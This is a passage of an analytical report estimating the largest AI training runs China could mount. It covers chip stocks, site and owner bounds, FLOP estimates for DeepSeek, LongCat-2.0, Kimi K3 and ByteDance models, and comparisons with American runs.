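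The same group's other documents use higher shares. Dean's forecast has China devoting 90 percent of its computing to advanced AI by the end of 2027, up from a starting share given as 20 percent in one place and 40 percent in another. In the essay on why America wins, China has 15 percent of the world's computing and brings 10 of those 15 percentage points, or two-thirds, into one national effort. The essay lists fast and nearly complete pooling among its conservative assumptions, because it is meant to show that America would stay ahead even under assumptions generous to China. These percentages are therefore better read as a high-end case than as a forecast of Beijing's policy.

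The zone is the more useful part, because chips on one campus could share a run, but real production is too low to fill it. Sending it 80 percent of Huawei's training chips for a full year would fill about a fifth of it. The scenario's 2 gigawatts of power would also be too little. At the VNET campus's 1.8 kilowatts per H100e, 2 million H100e would need 3.6 gigawatts before cooling.

### Would Beijing want to?

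The argument for pooling starts with China's shortage of AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US had five times as much AI computing power as China in 2024, but that US computing power was divided among several competing companies. A single Chinese project that combined most of the country's chips could come close to the largest American one, which no Chinese company can do alone. If China's leaders came to see advanced AI as decisive for national power, they would have an obvious reason to pool the chips. They already have the monitoring system and often tell companies which chips to use.

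China's AI policy, however, has mostly aimed to spread the use of AI across the economy and public services. In testimony to a US congressional committee, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers want AI to raise productivity in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The national "AI Plus" program exists to spread AI to those workplaces. The computing network fits the same aim. China Daily describes "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" meant to make processing power cheap for small companies. The ministry's plan for 2030 sets a national target of 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 10 million H100e, and the announcement does not mention a flagship model.

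Pooling would take chips from these users during a shortage. It would also replace several competing labs with one. Competition has served China well so far, with a number of companies releasing strong models on modest budgets.

The evidence from 2026 favors diffusion over pooling. The labs still compete, and there is no public sign of a central training site. The clearest indication is that Beijing let several companies each have a small number of H200s when it could have sent a large, uniform supply of these good training chips to one project.

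## What have the largest known Chinese training runs used?

The largest known Chinese pre-training run by number of chips is LongCat-2.0. The delivery company Meituan reportedly trained it on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, or roughly 17,000 to 38,000 H100e. The largest released Chinese model by total computation is probably Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, at about 2.2e25 FLOP. That is less than a twentieth of the computation used in the largest American run with a published estimate. ByteDance reportedly has a larger run under way.

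Chinese developers publish the size of their models more often than the training hardware they used, so most of the FLOP totals below are estimates. In the table, D marks a figure the developer disclosed, E an estimate and R a press report. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chips | Length | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
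| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 671 billion (D) | 37 billion (D) | 14.8 trillion (D) | 2,048 Nvidia H800s (D) | 54 days (E) | 3.3e24 (E) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (D) | 49 billion (D) | 33 trillion (D) | Unconfirmed, probably Nvidia (E) | Unknown | 9.7e24 (E) |
| LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (D) | 48 billion (D) | Over 35 trillion (D) | Over 50,000 domestic chips of unnamed type (R) | About 33 days (E) | 1.0e25 (E) |
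| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (D) | 104 billion (D) | 35 trillion, assumed (E) | Unconfirmed, probably Nvidia (E) | Unknown | 2.2e25 (E) |
| ByteDance model, unreleased | Up to 10 trillion (R) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4e25 to 2.4e26 (E) |

The table leaves out Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max because there is no reliable count of its active parameters or training tokens. It also leaves out *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September model that DeepSeek built for cheap deployment and described as a starting point for further scaling.

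### Estimating a run from its tokens

When a developer doesn't name its chips, the size of the model and of its training data still give an estimate:

run size (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

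DeepSeek V4-Pro shows the method at work. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, the model activates 49 billion parameters for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7e24 FLOP

At 35 percent training efficiency, about 3,600 H100s could do that in 90 days, or 7,200 in 45 days. The total alone isn't enough to tell which of these DeepSeek did, or whether it used H100s.

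DeepSeek V3 can be used to check the formula because DeepSeek disclosed the chip time as well as the tokens. The company reported 2.788 million H800-hours, including about 2.66 million for pre-training. At the H800's 16-bit speed, the pre-training hours could have delivered at most 9.5e24 FLOP. The formula gives 3.3e24, which implies an efficiency of 35 percent, well inside the normal range for large runs. Much of V3's training used 8-bit arithmetic, and relative to the H800's 8-bit speed the efficiency was about half that.

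Cunningham notes that the formula omits attention (the step in which each token draws on earlier ones), the routing of tokens to experts, the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers, and communication, and calls the result an order-of-magnitude figure. The formula also doesn't account for problems during training. When V4's loss jumped, DeepSeek rolled the run back a little and switched on a safeguard that slowed training by about 20 percent while active. DeepSeek used the safeguard only for short stretches, so the slowdown added little to the total.

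For Kimi K3, the missing number is the training data. Cunningham found that Moonshot had not disclosed its corpus and borrowed LongCat's 35 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 2.2e25 FLOP, and Cunningham's own figure is slightly higher, at 2.4e25. The result changes in proportion to the assumption:

| Tokens assumed for Kimi K3 | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for Kimi K2 | 9.7e24 | 3,600 |
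| 35 trillion, as for LongCat-2.0 | 2.2e25 | 8,100 |
| 100 trillion | 6.3e25 | 23,000 |

The figure of 15.5 trillion tokens comes from *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the previous generation. K3 was probably trained on more than that, though with that many tokens it would have needed no more computation than V4-Pro. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued that open models had neglected pre-training and that pre-training had to catch up with post-training. The top row is therefore better read as a minimum.

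The formula also leaves out the compute used to make the training data. ByteDance's research team, Seed, estimates that leading foreign laboratories may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them generated by other models, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*. To get 100 trillion usable tokens, a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 50 billion active parameters would need 1e26 FLOP to generate them all, ten times the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro.

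### Why parameter counts mislead

News reports usually rank models by total parameters, which are a poor guide to how much computing was used to train them. Kimi K3, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

Kimi K2 has more parameters than DeepSeek V3, a trillion compared with 671 billion, but its pre-training took slightly less computation, about 3.0e24 FLOP compared with 3.3e24. This is because the two models were trained on similar amounts of data, and K2 activates only 32 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.

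The mistake would be much bigger for LongCat-2.0. Cunningham calculates that if all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active for every token, training on the same data would have required 3.4e26 FLOP, 33 times the estimate for the actual run and close to the scale of the largest American runs. Conversely, the dense 400-billion-parameter model in the opening example would need slightly more computation than K3.

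Computation isn't a dependable measure of quality either. DeepSeek V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. It was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.5e24 FLOP, less than V3 took. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a later model the same size as V3, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods.

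Total parameters do matter for the hardware, because the chips have to hold every parameter in memory, active or not, which sets a minimum cluster size. The total parameter count also sets the size of each exchange between distant sites, which would be about 5.6 terabytes for K3.

### LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence that a Chinese developer can pre-train a very large model without Nvidia chips. Meituan previewed it in April 2026 and released it on June 30. According to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026), it was the largest model yet trained entirely on Chinese-made chips.

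The widely repeated chip count is uncertain. Cunningham and TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* both attribute the figure of more than 50,000 to Meituan. But according to *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, the company's official material gives neither a chip model nor a total count. Meituan's model card for *LongCat-2.0*, the page that accompanies the download, mentions only "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large groups of specialized AI chips. GMT8 Press reported that informants told the Chinese news outlet Jiemian in April that training had used 50,000 to 60,000 cards. These accounts agree, but they may all come from people at Meituan.

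#### Which chip?

Cunningham argues, based on memory capacity, that Meituan used the Ascend 910B. Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than the H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and named memory as the main bottleneck. The 910B has 64 gigabytes and the 910C has 128, so Cunningham ruled out the 910C.

That test doesn't rule out the 910C, because each 910C consists of two 64-gigabyte dies, and software can treat each die as a separate accelerator. Meituan also grouped its chips into superpods of up to 48 machines. If each machine holds eight chips, as AI servers usually do, a full superpod has 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's 910C supernode. The 910C is therefore at least as likely as the 910B, and Meituan may have counted dies rather than chips.

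The next table shows what each reading implies. It assumes 30 percent training efficiency and 58 percent of time spent on productive work, the middle of the range Cunningham considered.

| What the 50,000 accelerators were | H100e | Days needed for 1.0e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Ascend 910Bs | 17,000 | 40 |
| 25,000 Ascend 910Cs, counted by die | 19,000 | 35 |
| 50,000 Ascend 910Cs | 38,000 | 18 |

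Cunningham's base case is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. That is shorter than the 40 days in the table because Cunningham assumes a faster version of the 910B.

#### Is the claim plausible?

Cunningham concluded that Meituan's account is technically feasible and internally consistent. The computation, chip count, memory limit and network design all fit a run of about a month. Meituan had previously trained LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025).

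Cunningham took the 30 percent efficiency from Huawei's much smaller run, and nobody has published a figure for a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. An untuned system could be much less efficient. At the 12 percent that one team measured on Ascend 910Cs before optimizing its software, the run would take nearly three months instead of Cunningham's 33 days. But Cunningham's assumption that the cluster spent only 40 to 75 percent of its time making progress looks pessimistic. ByteDance's three-month job reached 97 percent, and Meituan wrote that pre-training had no rollbacks and no unrecoverable jumps in the loss. If Meituan lost only 8 to 30 percent of the time, the run would have taken three to four weeks.

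Meituan wrote in the model card that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours". But under the table's assumptions, it would have taken about 48 million hours on 910Bs or 21 million on full 910Cs. To finish in even ten million hours, every accelerator would have had to sustain 280 trillion operations a second, the full rated speed of the slowest 910B. Meituan must have meant tens of millions of hours, or millions of days.

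Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took, its efficiency, its failure rate or the time spent saving and restoring progress. It is also unclear whether all 50,000 chips worked on the final run at once, since a developer can keep part of a cluster for experiments. On half the chips, Cunningham's run would have taken a little over two months, which is still an ordinary length.

Much of the engineering went into making up for weak chips. Meituan's sparse attention reduces how much earlier text the model examines at each step. A block of 135 billion parameters stores common token patterns, replacing some calculation with memory lookups. The engineers divided the work among the chips in six ways and joined the superpods with a specialized network, which the company credits with raising throughput by about 30 percent.

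LongCat-2.0 and V4-Pro used almost the same amount of computation, but LongCat's cluster was five to ten times as large as the 3,600 H100s that could have trained V4-Pro in 90 days. LongCat's run was probably much shorter, and its chips delivered a smaller share of their rated speed. So a larger cluster doesn't necessarily mean that a run used more computation. Outside benchmarks put LongCat-2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which are well below the best models.

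### Other training on domestic chips

Yicai Global reported in December 2026 that ByteDance had also completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, but did not say which chips or how many. ByteDance expects the experience to prepare it for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese processors, which suggests that it still trains its biggest models on other chips.

The other well-documented case is a post-training run. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how engineers adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek V4-Pro on Ascend 910C supernodes to specialize it in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports the Shenzhen government's figure of 1,000 chips for what is probably the same project.

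The engineers started with an openly available recipe that reached 11.67 percent training efficiency. They measured that communication took 52 percent of the chips' working time, mostly because chips had to combine partial results and pass data along the pipeline. About a quarter of the remaining time went to V4's sparse attention, during which the chips' arithmetic units were mostly idle, waiting for data from memory. The engineers changed how they divided the model, moved some work to the ordinary processors and rewrote the slowest routines, which raised efficiency to 34.22 percent.

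This supports the 30 percent that Cunningham assumed for LongCat, at least on a small cluster, and shows how much a developer can lose by moving a model designed on Nvidia chips to Ascends without such work. It doesn't show that 910Cs could have pre-trained V4-Pro at scale. A thousand 910Cs equal about 770 H100e, and even at the improved efficiency they would have needed about 14 months to do the 9.7e24 FLOP of pre-training.

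DeepSeek's own use of Ascends is less clear. When DeepSeek previewed V4, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support the model, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Neither Huawei nor Reuters specified the stage of training. The technical report describes tests of one key routine on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the released version of that routine runs on Nvidia's CUDA.

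### ByteDance's larger model

On August 7, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Asharq Al-Awsat's summary of the report, *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026), compared the model's size with that of Anthropic's Mythos. Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) mentioned separate reports that ByteDance was in the early stages of planning a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. The two reports may describe different projects, or one project whose size ByteDance hasn't settled.

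Total parameters can't fix the size of the run, but the other Chinese models allow a rough range. V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0 and Kimi K3 each activate between 3 and 4 percent of their parameters. If a 10-trillion-parameter model activated between 2 and 4 percent, it would use 200 to 400 billion for each token. With 35 to 100 trillion training tokens:

- low case: 6 × 200 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 4e25 FLOP
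- high case: 6 × 400 billion × 100 trillion ≈ 2.4e26 FLOP

Over 90 days at 35 percent efficiency, the low case would occupy about 16,000 H100s and the high case about 89,000. Even the low case would be nearly twice the estimate for K3. The high case would be the first known Chinese run above 1e26 FLOP, which the US government used in 2023 as its threshold for reporting large training runs. Both cases depend on a press report about a model that ByteDance hasn't announced.

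### Where the largest runs take place

Graylin and colleagues conclude that China's frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips at foreign partners, based on conversations at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Practitioners there repeatedly described Huawei's accelerators as about two generations behind the leading international chips, and one called them "less than H100". The practitioners are unnamed, and their testimony doesn't identify a specific cluster or model.

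The Carnegie Endowment's report on Alibaba and ByteDance supports the same conclusion. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, wrote after K3's release that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs outside China, according to The Decoder. Smaller developers have little reason to care where a rented cluster is. Denain and Wu found in the developers' stock-market filings that MiniMax does all its research on cloud services and Z.ai mostly uses other companies' machines.

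It is not known where Kimi K3 was trained. Moonshot's release lists hardware used for its benchmarks, including an Nvidia H200, an L20 (a weaker Nvidia chip made for China) and a chip from an unidentified vendor, but nothing in it connects these chips to the training cluster. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that Moonshot didn't disclose where the H200s were.

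A K3-sized run of 2.2e25 FLOP would fit easily into offshore capacity. Tencent's 15,000 rented Blackwells could finish it in about 19 days at 35 percent efficiency. The same run is possible on domestic hardware but would take much more chip time. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in about five.

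A run abroad uses chips from the offshore total, not the in-country stock. If K3 was trained abroad, its estimated 8,100 H100s would be about 0.8 percent of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese firms use offshore. Among the largest runs, only LongCat-2.0 is documented well enough as a run on domestic chips to compare with the in-country stock, and Meituan hasn't published where it took place. The known in-country runs may also be small more because firms prefer the better chips abroad than because of any limit on what the chips in China could do.

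### The American yardstick

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5e26 FLOP, which is about 23 times the estimate for Kimi K3 and 50 times the estimate for LongCat-2.0. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI's totals can include post-training and the Chinese figures here cover only pre-training.

Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest American run. The leading American companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train their models, so newer figures are guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for the newest American models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that is right, they took about 60 times as much compute to train as K3.

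American developers passed 1e26 FLOP in February 2025 with Grok 3, according to Epoch AI, and no released Chinese model is known to have reached that level. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating back from Grok 4 at that rate suggests that the largest American runs were the size of K3 around mid-2023, three years before Moonshot released it.

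The performance gap is much smaller than three years. K3 ranked first in a blind test of front-end coding when it came out, ahead of Claude Fable 5, although Moonshot placed it behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot reported that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computation as K2 did. Chinese developers have also had stronger foreign models to learn from. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to train its models.

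## What bounds follow, and where do the known runs fall?

One run on all of Huawei's Horinger campus could use about 81,000 H100e, or 3 percent of the 2.5 million in mainland China. The largest single owner could probably commit about 6 percent, and a state project about 16 percent. In 90 days, Horinger would deliver roughly 1.9e26 FLOP, the largest owner's share 3.5e26 and the state project's share 9.2e26. Kimi K3, probably the largest released Chinese model by computation, used about an eighth of what Horinger could now deliver in 90 days.

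### Why the discounts can't simply be multiplied

Four of the five discounts come with a percentage. The largest chip type, the Ascend 910C, makes up 28 percent of the stock. Horinger holds 3.2 percent. ByteDance, the largest owner, has about 12 percent. ChinaTalk's count of the work that China's chips do leaves 78 percent of them free. Multiplying the four gives:

0.28 × 0.032 × 0.12 × 0.78 ≈ 0.0008

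That is about 2,100 H100e. By this estimate, China's largest possible run would be about the size of DeepSeek's V3 run, which used 2,048 H800s in 2024. But Meituan used at least eight times as many for LongCat-2.0.

Multiplying the percentages is invalid because they are not independent. Huawei owns all the chips at Horinger, and Epoch AI thinks they are 910Cs with some 910Bs. If the percentages were independent, 910Cs would make up 28 percent of the chips there, as they do nationally, and ByteDance would own 12 percent of them. A developer that chooses Horinger has already chosen one owner and mostly one type of chip, so multiplying by the national shares for both makes the answer about 30 times too small.

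The better method fixes the place first and then asks only about the chips that stand there:

usable chips = chips at the chosen sites × share of one type × share the owner can free

At Horinger the second factor is close to 1. At Huawei's Wuhu campus, which mixes four types of chip, it is about a third, which reduces the campus's 53,000 H100e to 18,000. The table shows which discounts remain in each case.

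| Discount | One existing site | One owner | State pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed chips | Applies only at mixed sites | Mostly avoidable, with one type per site | Already in the starting figure |
| Cluster size | Already in the starting figure | Limits each site's part | Limits each site's part |
| Dispersion | None | A few percent for a few large sites | Rules out many small sites |
| Service commitments | Depends on the site's customers | Applies | Applies in part |
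| Ownership | None if the owner agrees | Already in the starting figure | Overridden by the state |

### The three cases

The central estimate for a training run at one existing site is 81,000 H100e, at Horinger. Reaching it would require Huawei to move its other customers out and connect all three working buildings. Without that connection, the run would have to fit in the largest building, which holds about 40,000. The VNET campus in Ulanqab may hold 123,000, but Epoch AI is less sure what chips are there. A run at one site could therefore use 1.6 to 4.9 percent of the stock.

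The stock and the site have to be counted at the same date. ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e stops around the end of 2025, when Horinger had 19,000, or about 1 percent. Dividing Horinger's later total of 81,000 by the same count would wrongly give 4.5 percent. The campus has grown much faster than the country's stock.

The one-owner case starts from ByteDance's estimated 300,000 H100e and subtracts what its services need. ChinaTalk's figure of 431,000 H100e installed for inference is 17 percent of the national stock, but usage has multiplied since then, and recommendation systems alone took about half of Meta's AI computing in 2025. If ByteDance also kept half for its services, it could commit 150,000 to one run. If it held only 125,000, the smallest plausible number, it could commit about 60,000. If it held 500,000, the largest plausible number, and kept only 30 percent for its services,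 it could commit 350,000, though it would have to move much of its inference to H20s. The low end is below Horinger's figure because the one-site case assumes an empty campus. The one-owner case is the least certain of the three because nobody has published ByteDance's holding.

The estimate for state pooling starts from China's 910Cs, which total about 700,000 H100e. Customers already own these chips and are using most of them. If officials could free 60 percent, the project would have about 400,000 H100e. Freeing 30 percent would give 200,000, and reaching 700,000 would take every 910C in the country. The 60 percent is a guess, but two other calculations give totals of the same order. Steering 80 percent of a year's output of Huawei's training chips to one project would supply 390,000 H100e, and China's 18 largest sites probably hold about 550,000. Many of the same chips are counted in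 all three totals, so the totals can't be added together.

The total stock of AI chips in China is an upper bound that no single training run could reach. Using all of it would mean running one job on dozens of chip types at hundreds of sites, with every AI service in the country switched off.

At the H100's 16-bit speed and 30 percent training efficiency, one H100e delivers in 90 days:

9.89e14 × 0.30 × 7.78e6 ≈ 2.3e21 FLOP

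| Case | H100e (range) | Share of stock | FLOP in 90 days (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One existing site | 81,000 (40,000 to 123,000) | 3.2% | 1.9e26 (9e25 to 2.8e26) |
| One owner | 150,000 (60,000 to 350,000) | 6% | 3.5e26 (1.4e26 to 8e26) |
| State pooling | 400,000 (200,000 to 700,000) | 16% | 9.2e26 (4.6e26 to 1.6e27) |
| Ceiling: whole stock | 2.5 million (1.8 to 4 million) | 100% | 5.8e27 (4.2e27 to 9.2e27) |

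At the end of 2025, the pool of 910Cs was about 0.5 million H100e, which would have been enough for 1.2e27 FLOP if every chip had been available.

Berg and Ho's estimate for an American national project is an upper bound of this kind. They assume that the whole projected stock is used for one run for 100 days, at 40 percent efficiency and the H100's 8-bit speed. The same method applied to China's 2.5 million H100e gives 1.7e28 FLOP, more than 18 times the state-pooling figure. The higher speed, higher efficiency and ten extra days together account for a factor of about three, and the assumption that every chip can join the run accounts for a factor of six.

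### Efficiency and duration

FLOP totals rise and fall in proportion to both the efficiency and the length of the run.

| Efficiency and length | One site | One owner | State pooling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, 90 days | 7.5e25 | 1.4e26 | 3.7e26 | 2.3e27 |
| 30%, 30 days | 6.2e25 | 1.2e26 | 3.1e26 | 1.9e27 |
| 30%, 90 days | 1.9e26 | 3.5e26 | 9.2e26 | 5.8e27 |
| 30%, 180 days | 3.7e26 | 6.9e26 | 1.8e27 | 1.2e28 |
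| 50%, 90 days | 3.1e26 | 5.8e26 | 1.5e27 | 9.6e27 |

The 90 and 180 days match current practice. Pre-training usually takes three to six months, according to people with knowledge of ByteDance's large model cited in 凤凰网's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* report.

Engineers in Shenzhen got the 12 percent from 910Cs before they tuned their software, and the 50 percent is Huawei's own result with a dense model. No lab would start a 90-day run at 12 percent if a few weeks of engineering could nearly triple it, so the bottom of that range is unlikely. Even on Nvidia chips, a run may not reach 30 percent. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for Chinese runs, below Epoch AI's usual figure, because the H800 has slower links than the H100.

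The table also leaves out time lost to failures. Horinger has roughly 105,000 chips, and a job of about that size loses 13 percent of its time even with fast recovery. A 90-day run would therefore make about 78 days of progress.

By contrast, a developer that trains in 8-bit formats can do up to twice as much training as the table shows. This gain isn't available on the 910C, which makes up most of the one-site and state-pooling cases. Chinese developers are already moving to smaller formats. For example, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, with training that takes the lower precision into account.

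The bounds would fall much further if Huawei's 910C trains slightly worse than Nvidia's H20, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* claims. The H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so Horinger's chips would be worth about 16,000 H100e and the one-site bound would drop to 3.6e25 FLOP, less than twice the size of K3. The claim is hard to reconcile with the 16-chip test in which Huawei's older 910B generation trained as fast as the H20. A 910C has about twice the rated speed of a 910B, so it should train clearly faster than the H20 unless its software or network is much worse.

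### Where the known runs fall

| Run | FLOP | Share of one-site bound | Days on all of Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3e24 | 2% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7e24 | 5% | 5 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0e25 | 5% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.2e25 | 12% | 11 |
| ByteDance's unreleased model | 4e25 to 2.4e26 | 21% to 128% | 19 to 116 |
| Grok 4 (United States) | 5e26 | 270% | 241 |

The last column shows how long each run would take on Horinger's chips at 30 percent efficiency. These times only indicate the size of each run, since nobody has reported that any of these models trained there.

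LongCat-2.0 used more chips than any other known run on domestic hardware, so its distance from the bound is worth taking apart. The bound is about 19 times the run. If Meituan used 50,000 Ascend 910Bs, or 17,000 H100e, the gap breaks down as:

- 4.8 times as many chips at Horinger
- 2.3 times as many days (90 compared with 40)
- 1.7 times from unproductive time, since the LongCat estimate assumes that the cluster made progress only 58 percent of the time

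If Meituan used full 910Cs, its 38,000 H100e would be nearly half of Horinger's total. The run would have taken about 18 days, a fifth of the 90 days in the bound, and its short length would be the largest part of the gap. Measured in chips, LongCat used 0.7 to 1.5 percent of the in-country stock, not far from the 1.6 percent in Horinger's largest building.

#### Why the runs are so much smaller

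The runs look small against today's one-site bound partly because of when they were trained. Horinger had 19,000 H100e until the spring of 2026, then reached 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, Meituan released LongCat in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so all three had finished pre-training before Horinger reached its present size. With 19,000 H100e, the one-site bound was 4.4e25 FLOP. V4-Pro and LongCat each used nearly a quarter of that, and K3 used half. LongCat's cluster may have been larger than Horinger was at the time. The VNET campus could also have been larger than Horinger then, so these fractions may be too high, but the runs still look much larger against the sites that existed at the time.

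The developers also don't control such sites. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan are not among China's largest chip owners, and labs spend most of their research computing on work other than final runs. Denain and Wu point out that a lagging company should be able to skip some of this work, because leading labs have already shown which ideas succeed. MiniMax, which spent 23 percent of its research computing on final runs, fits that idea, but Z.ai, at 12 percent, doesn't. A lab that raised its share from 12 to 50 percent could make its final run about four times as large with the same chips. Four times K3 would be 9e25 FLOP, half the one-site bound.

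Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so concentrated on research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

The need to serve the finished model also limits the size of a training run. A model with more active parameters takes more computation to run for each user, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's release because it ran short of computing power. A lab that can't serve a model has little reason to train it, even if it could borrow a big enough cluster for three months.

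Chinese runs will probably move closer to the bound. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* cites a Reuters report that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, about the size of K3. A commenter on *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a 2026 LessWrong post, thought that a model with 200 to 300 billion active parameters, built for the hardware available in China, might appear in 2027. Training it on 35 to 100 trillion tokens would take 4e25 to 1.8e26 FLOP, and the top of that range almost equals the one-site bound. These are rough guesses, since the same commenter first estimated that K3 had 65 billion active parameters and it has 104 billion.

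ByteDance's unreleased model is the best test of the bound. In the high case, training it would take 116 days on all of Horinger, or 76 days on the VNET campus if that site holds 123,000 H100e. In the low case, training would use one-fifth of Horinger's 90-day capacity. The *Financial Times*' sources said that ByteDance would decide the exact size later.

### Runs outside China

Runs on rented chips abroad, perhaps including K3's, draw on the offshore total, so they need a separate bound. Tencent's public deal to rent 15,000 Blackwells, equal to about 38,000 H100e, gives a minimum. At 35 percent efficiency, those chips could deliver 1.0e26 FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic, and up to twice that with 8-bit training. That would match Horinger with a seventh as many chips. The ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor could be larger, but no reliable count of its chips is public, and it was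 the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's simulation.

A Chinese company can therefore train a model several times the size of K3 abroad without combining chips from several sites or owners. For a developer with access to such a cluster, the domestic bound matters mainly if the United States or the host country cuts off access to the rented chips.

### Huawei's 1.1 million chips

In 2025 an argument of the same form circulated about Huawei, which was said to have the parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, equal in 16-bit speed to about 350,000 Blackwells. In a single training system, they would match OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, as planned for completion in mid-2026. The person who made the argument thought Huawei was much more likely to sell the chips piecemeal.

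The count has held up well. China had about 650,000 910Cs at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 430,000 more in 2026, for a total of 1.08 million. Production was limited by memory, not by processors. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that large-scale production of Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of the advanced capacity it expected SMIC, China's main chip maker, to have by the end of 2025.

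The conversion to Blackwells is also correct on paper. Cunningham matched 16,000 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells, and at that ratio 1.1 million 910Cs equal roughly 340,000 to 380,000 Blackwells. But the ratio overstates what the 910Cs could do in training. Cunningham estimates that it takes eight to ten 910Cs to match one GB300, so 1.1 million would match 110,000 to 140,000 GB300s, well under half of the Abilene campus.

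The argument depends most on its condition that all 1.1 million chips go into one system. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need about 1.65 gigawatts of IT power, more than seven times the VNET campus's capacity. Horinger holds about a tenth of that number of chips. In a like-for-like comparison of one Chinese site with one American site, Horinger's 81,000 H100e are 9 percent of the 875,000 planned for Abilene.

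If the state pooled the 1.1 million chips and 60 percent could be freed, they would supply about 510,000 H100e and 1.2e27 FLOP in 90 days. The Abilene chips could do 2.0e27 at the same efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic, or up to 4.0e27 in 8-bit formats. The argument is therefore sound about parts but about three times too optimistic about training, even if Beijing had ordered the pooling.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a looser version of the argument on a podcast in 2026 when he asked why China couldn't use four or ten times as many weaker chips. ChinaTalk answered with two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e, one with 1.55 million mostly strong chips and the other with about 7 million weak ones. It concluded that the second country could not train the next generation of leading models however many chips it added. China had nearly 5 million chips totaling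 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, so its stock looks much more like the second country's.

"Could not" is too strong. In synchronous training, chips wait for late updates, so a slow network lengthens training but doesn't change the result. ChinaTalk had warned that slow communication might leave a model's updates out of step and cause training to fail. LongCat-2.0 is a very large model trained on weak chips, although its run was far smaller than the leading American runs.

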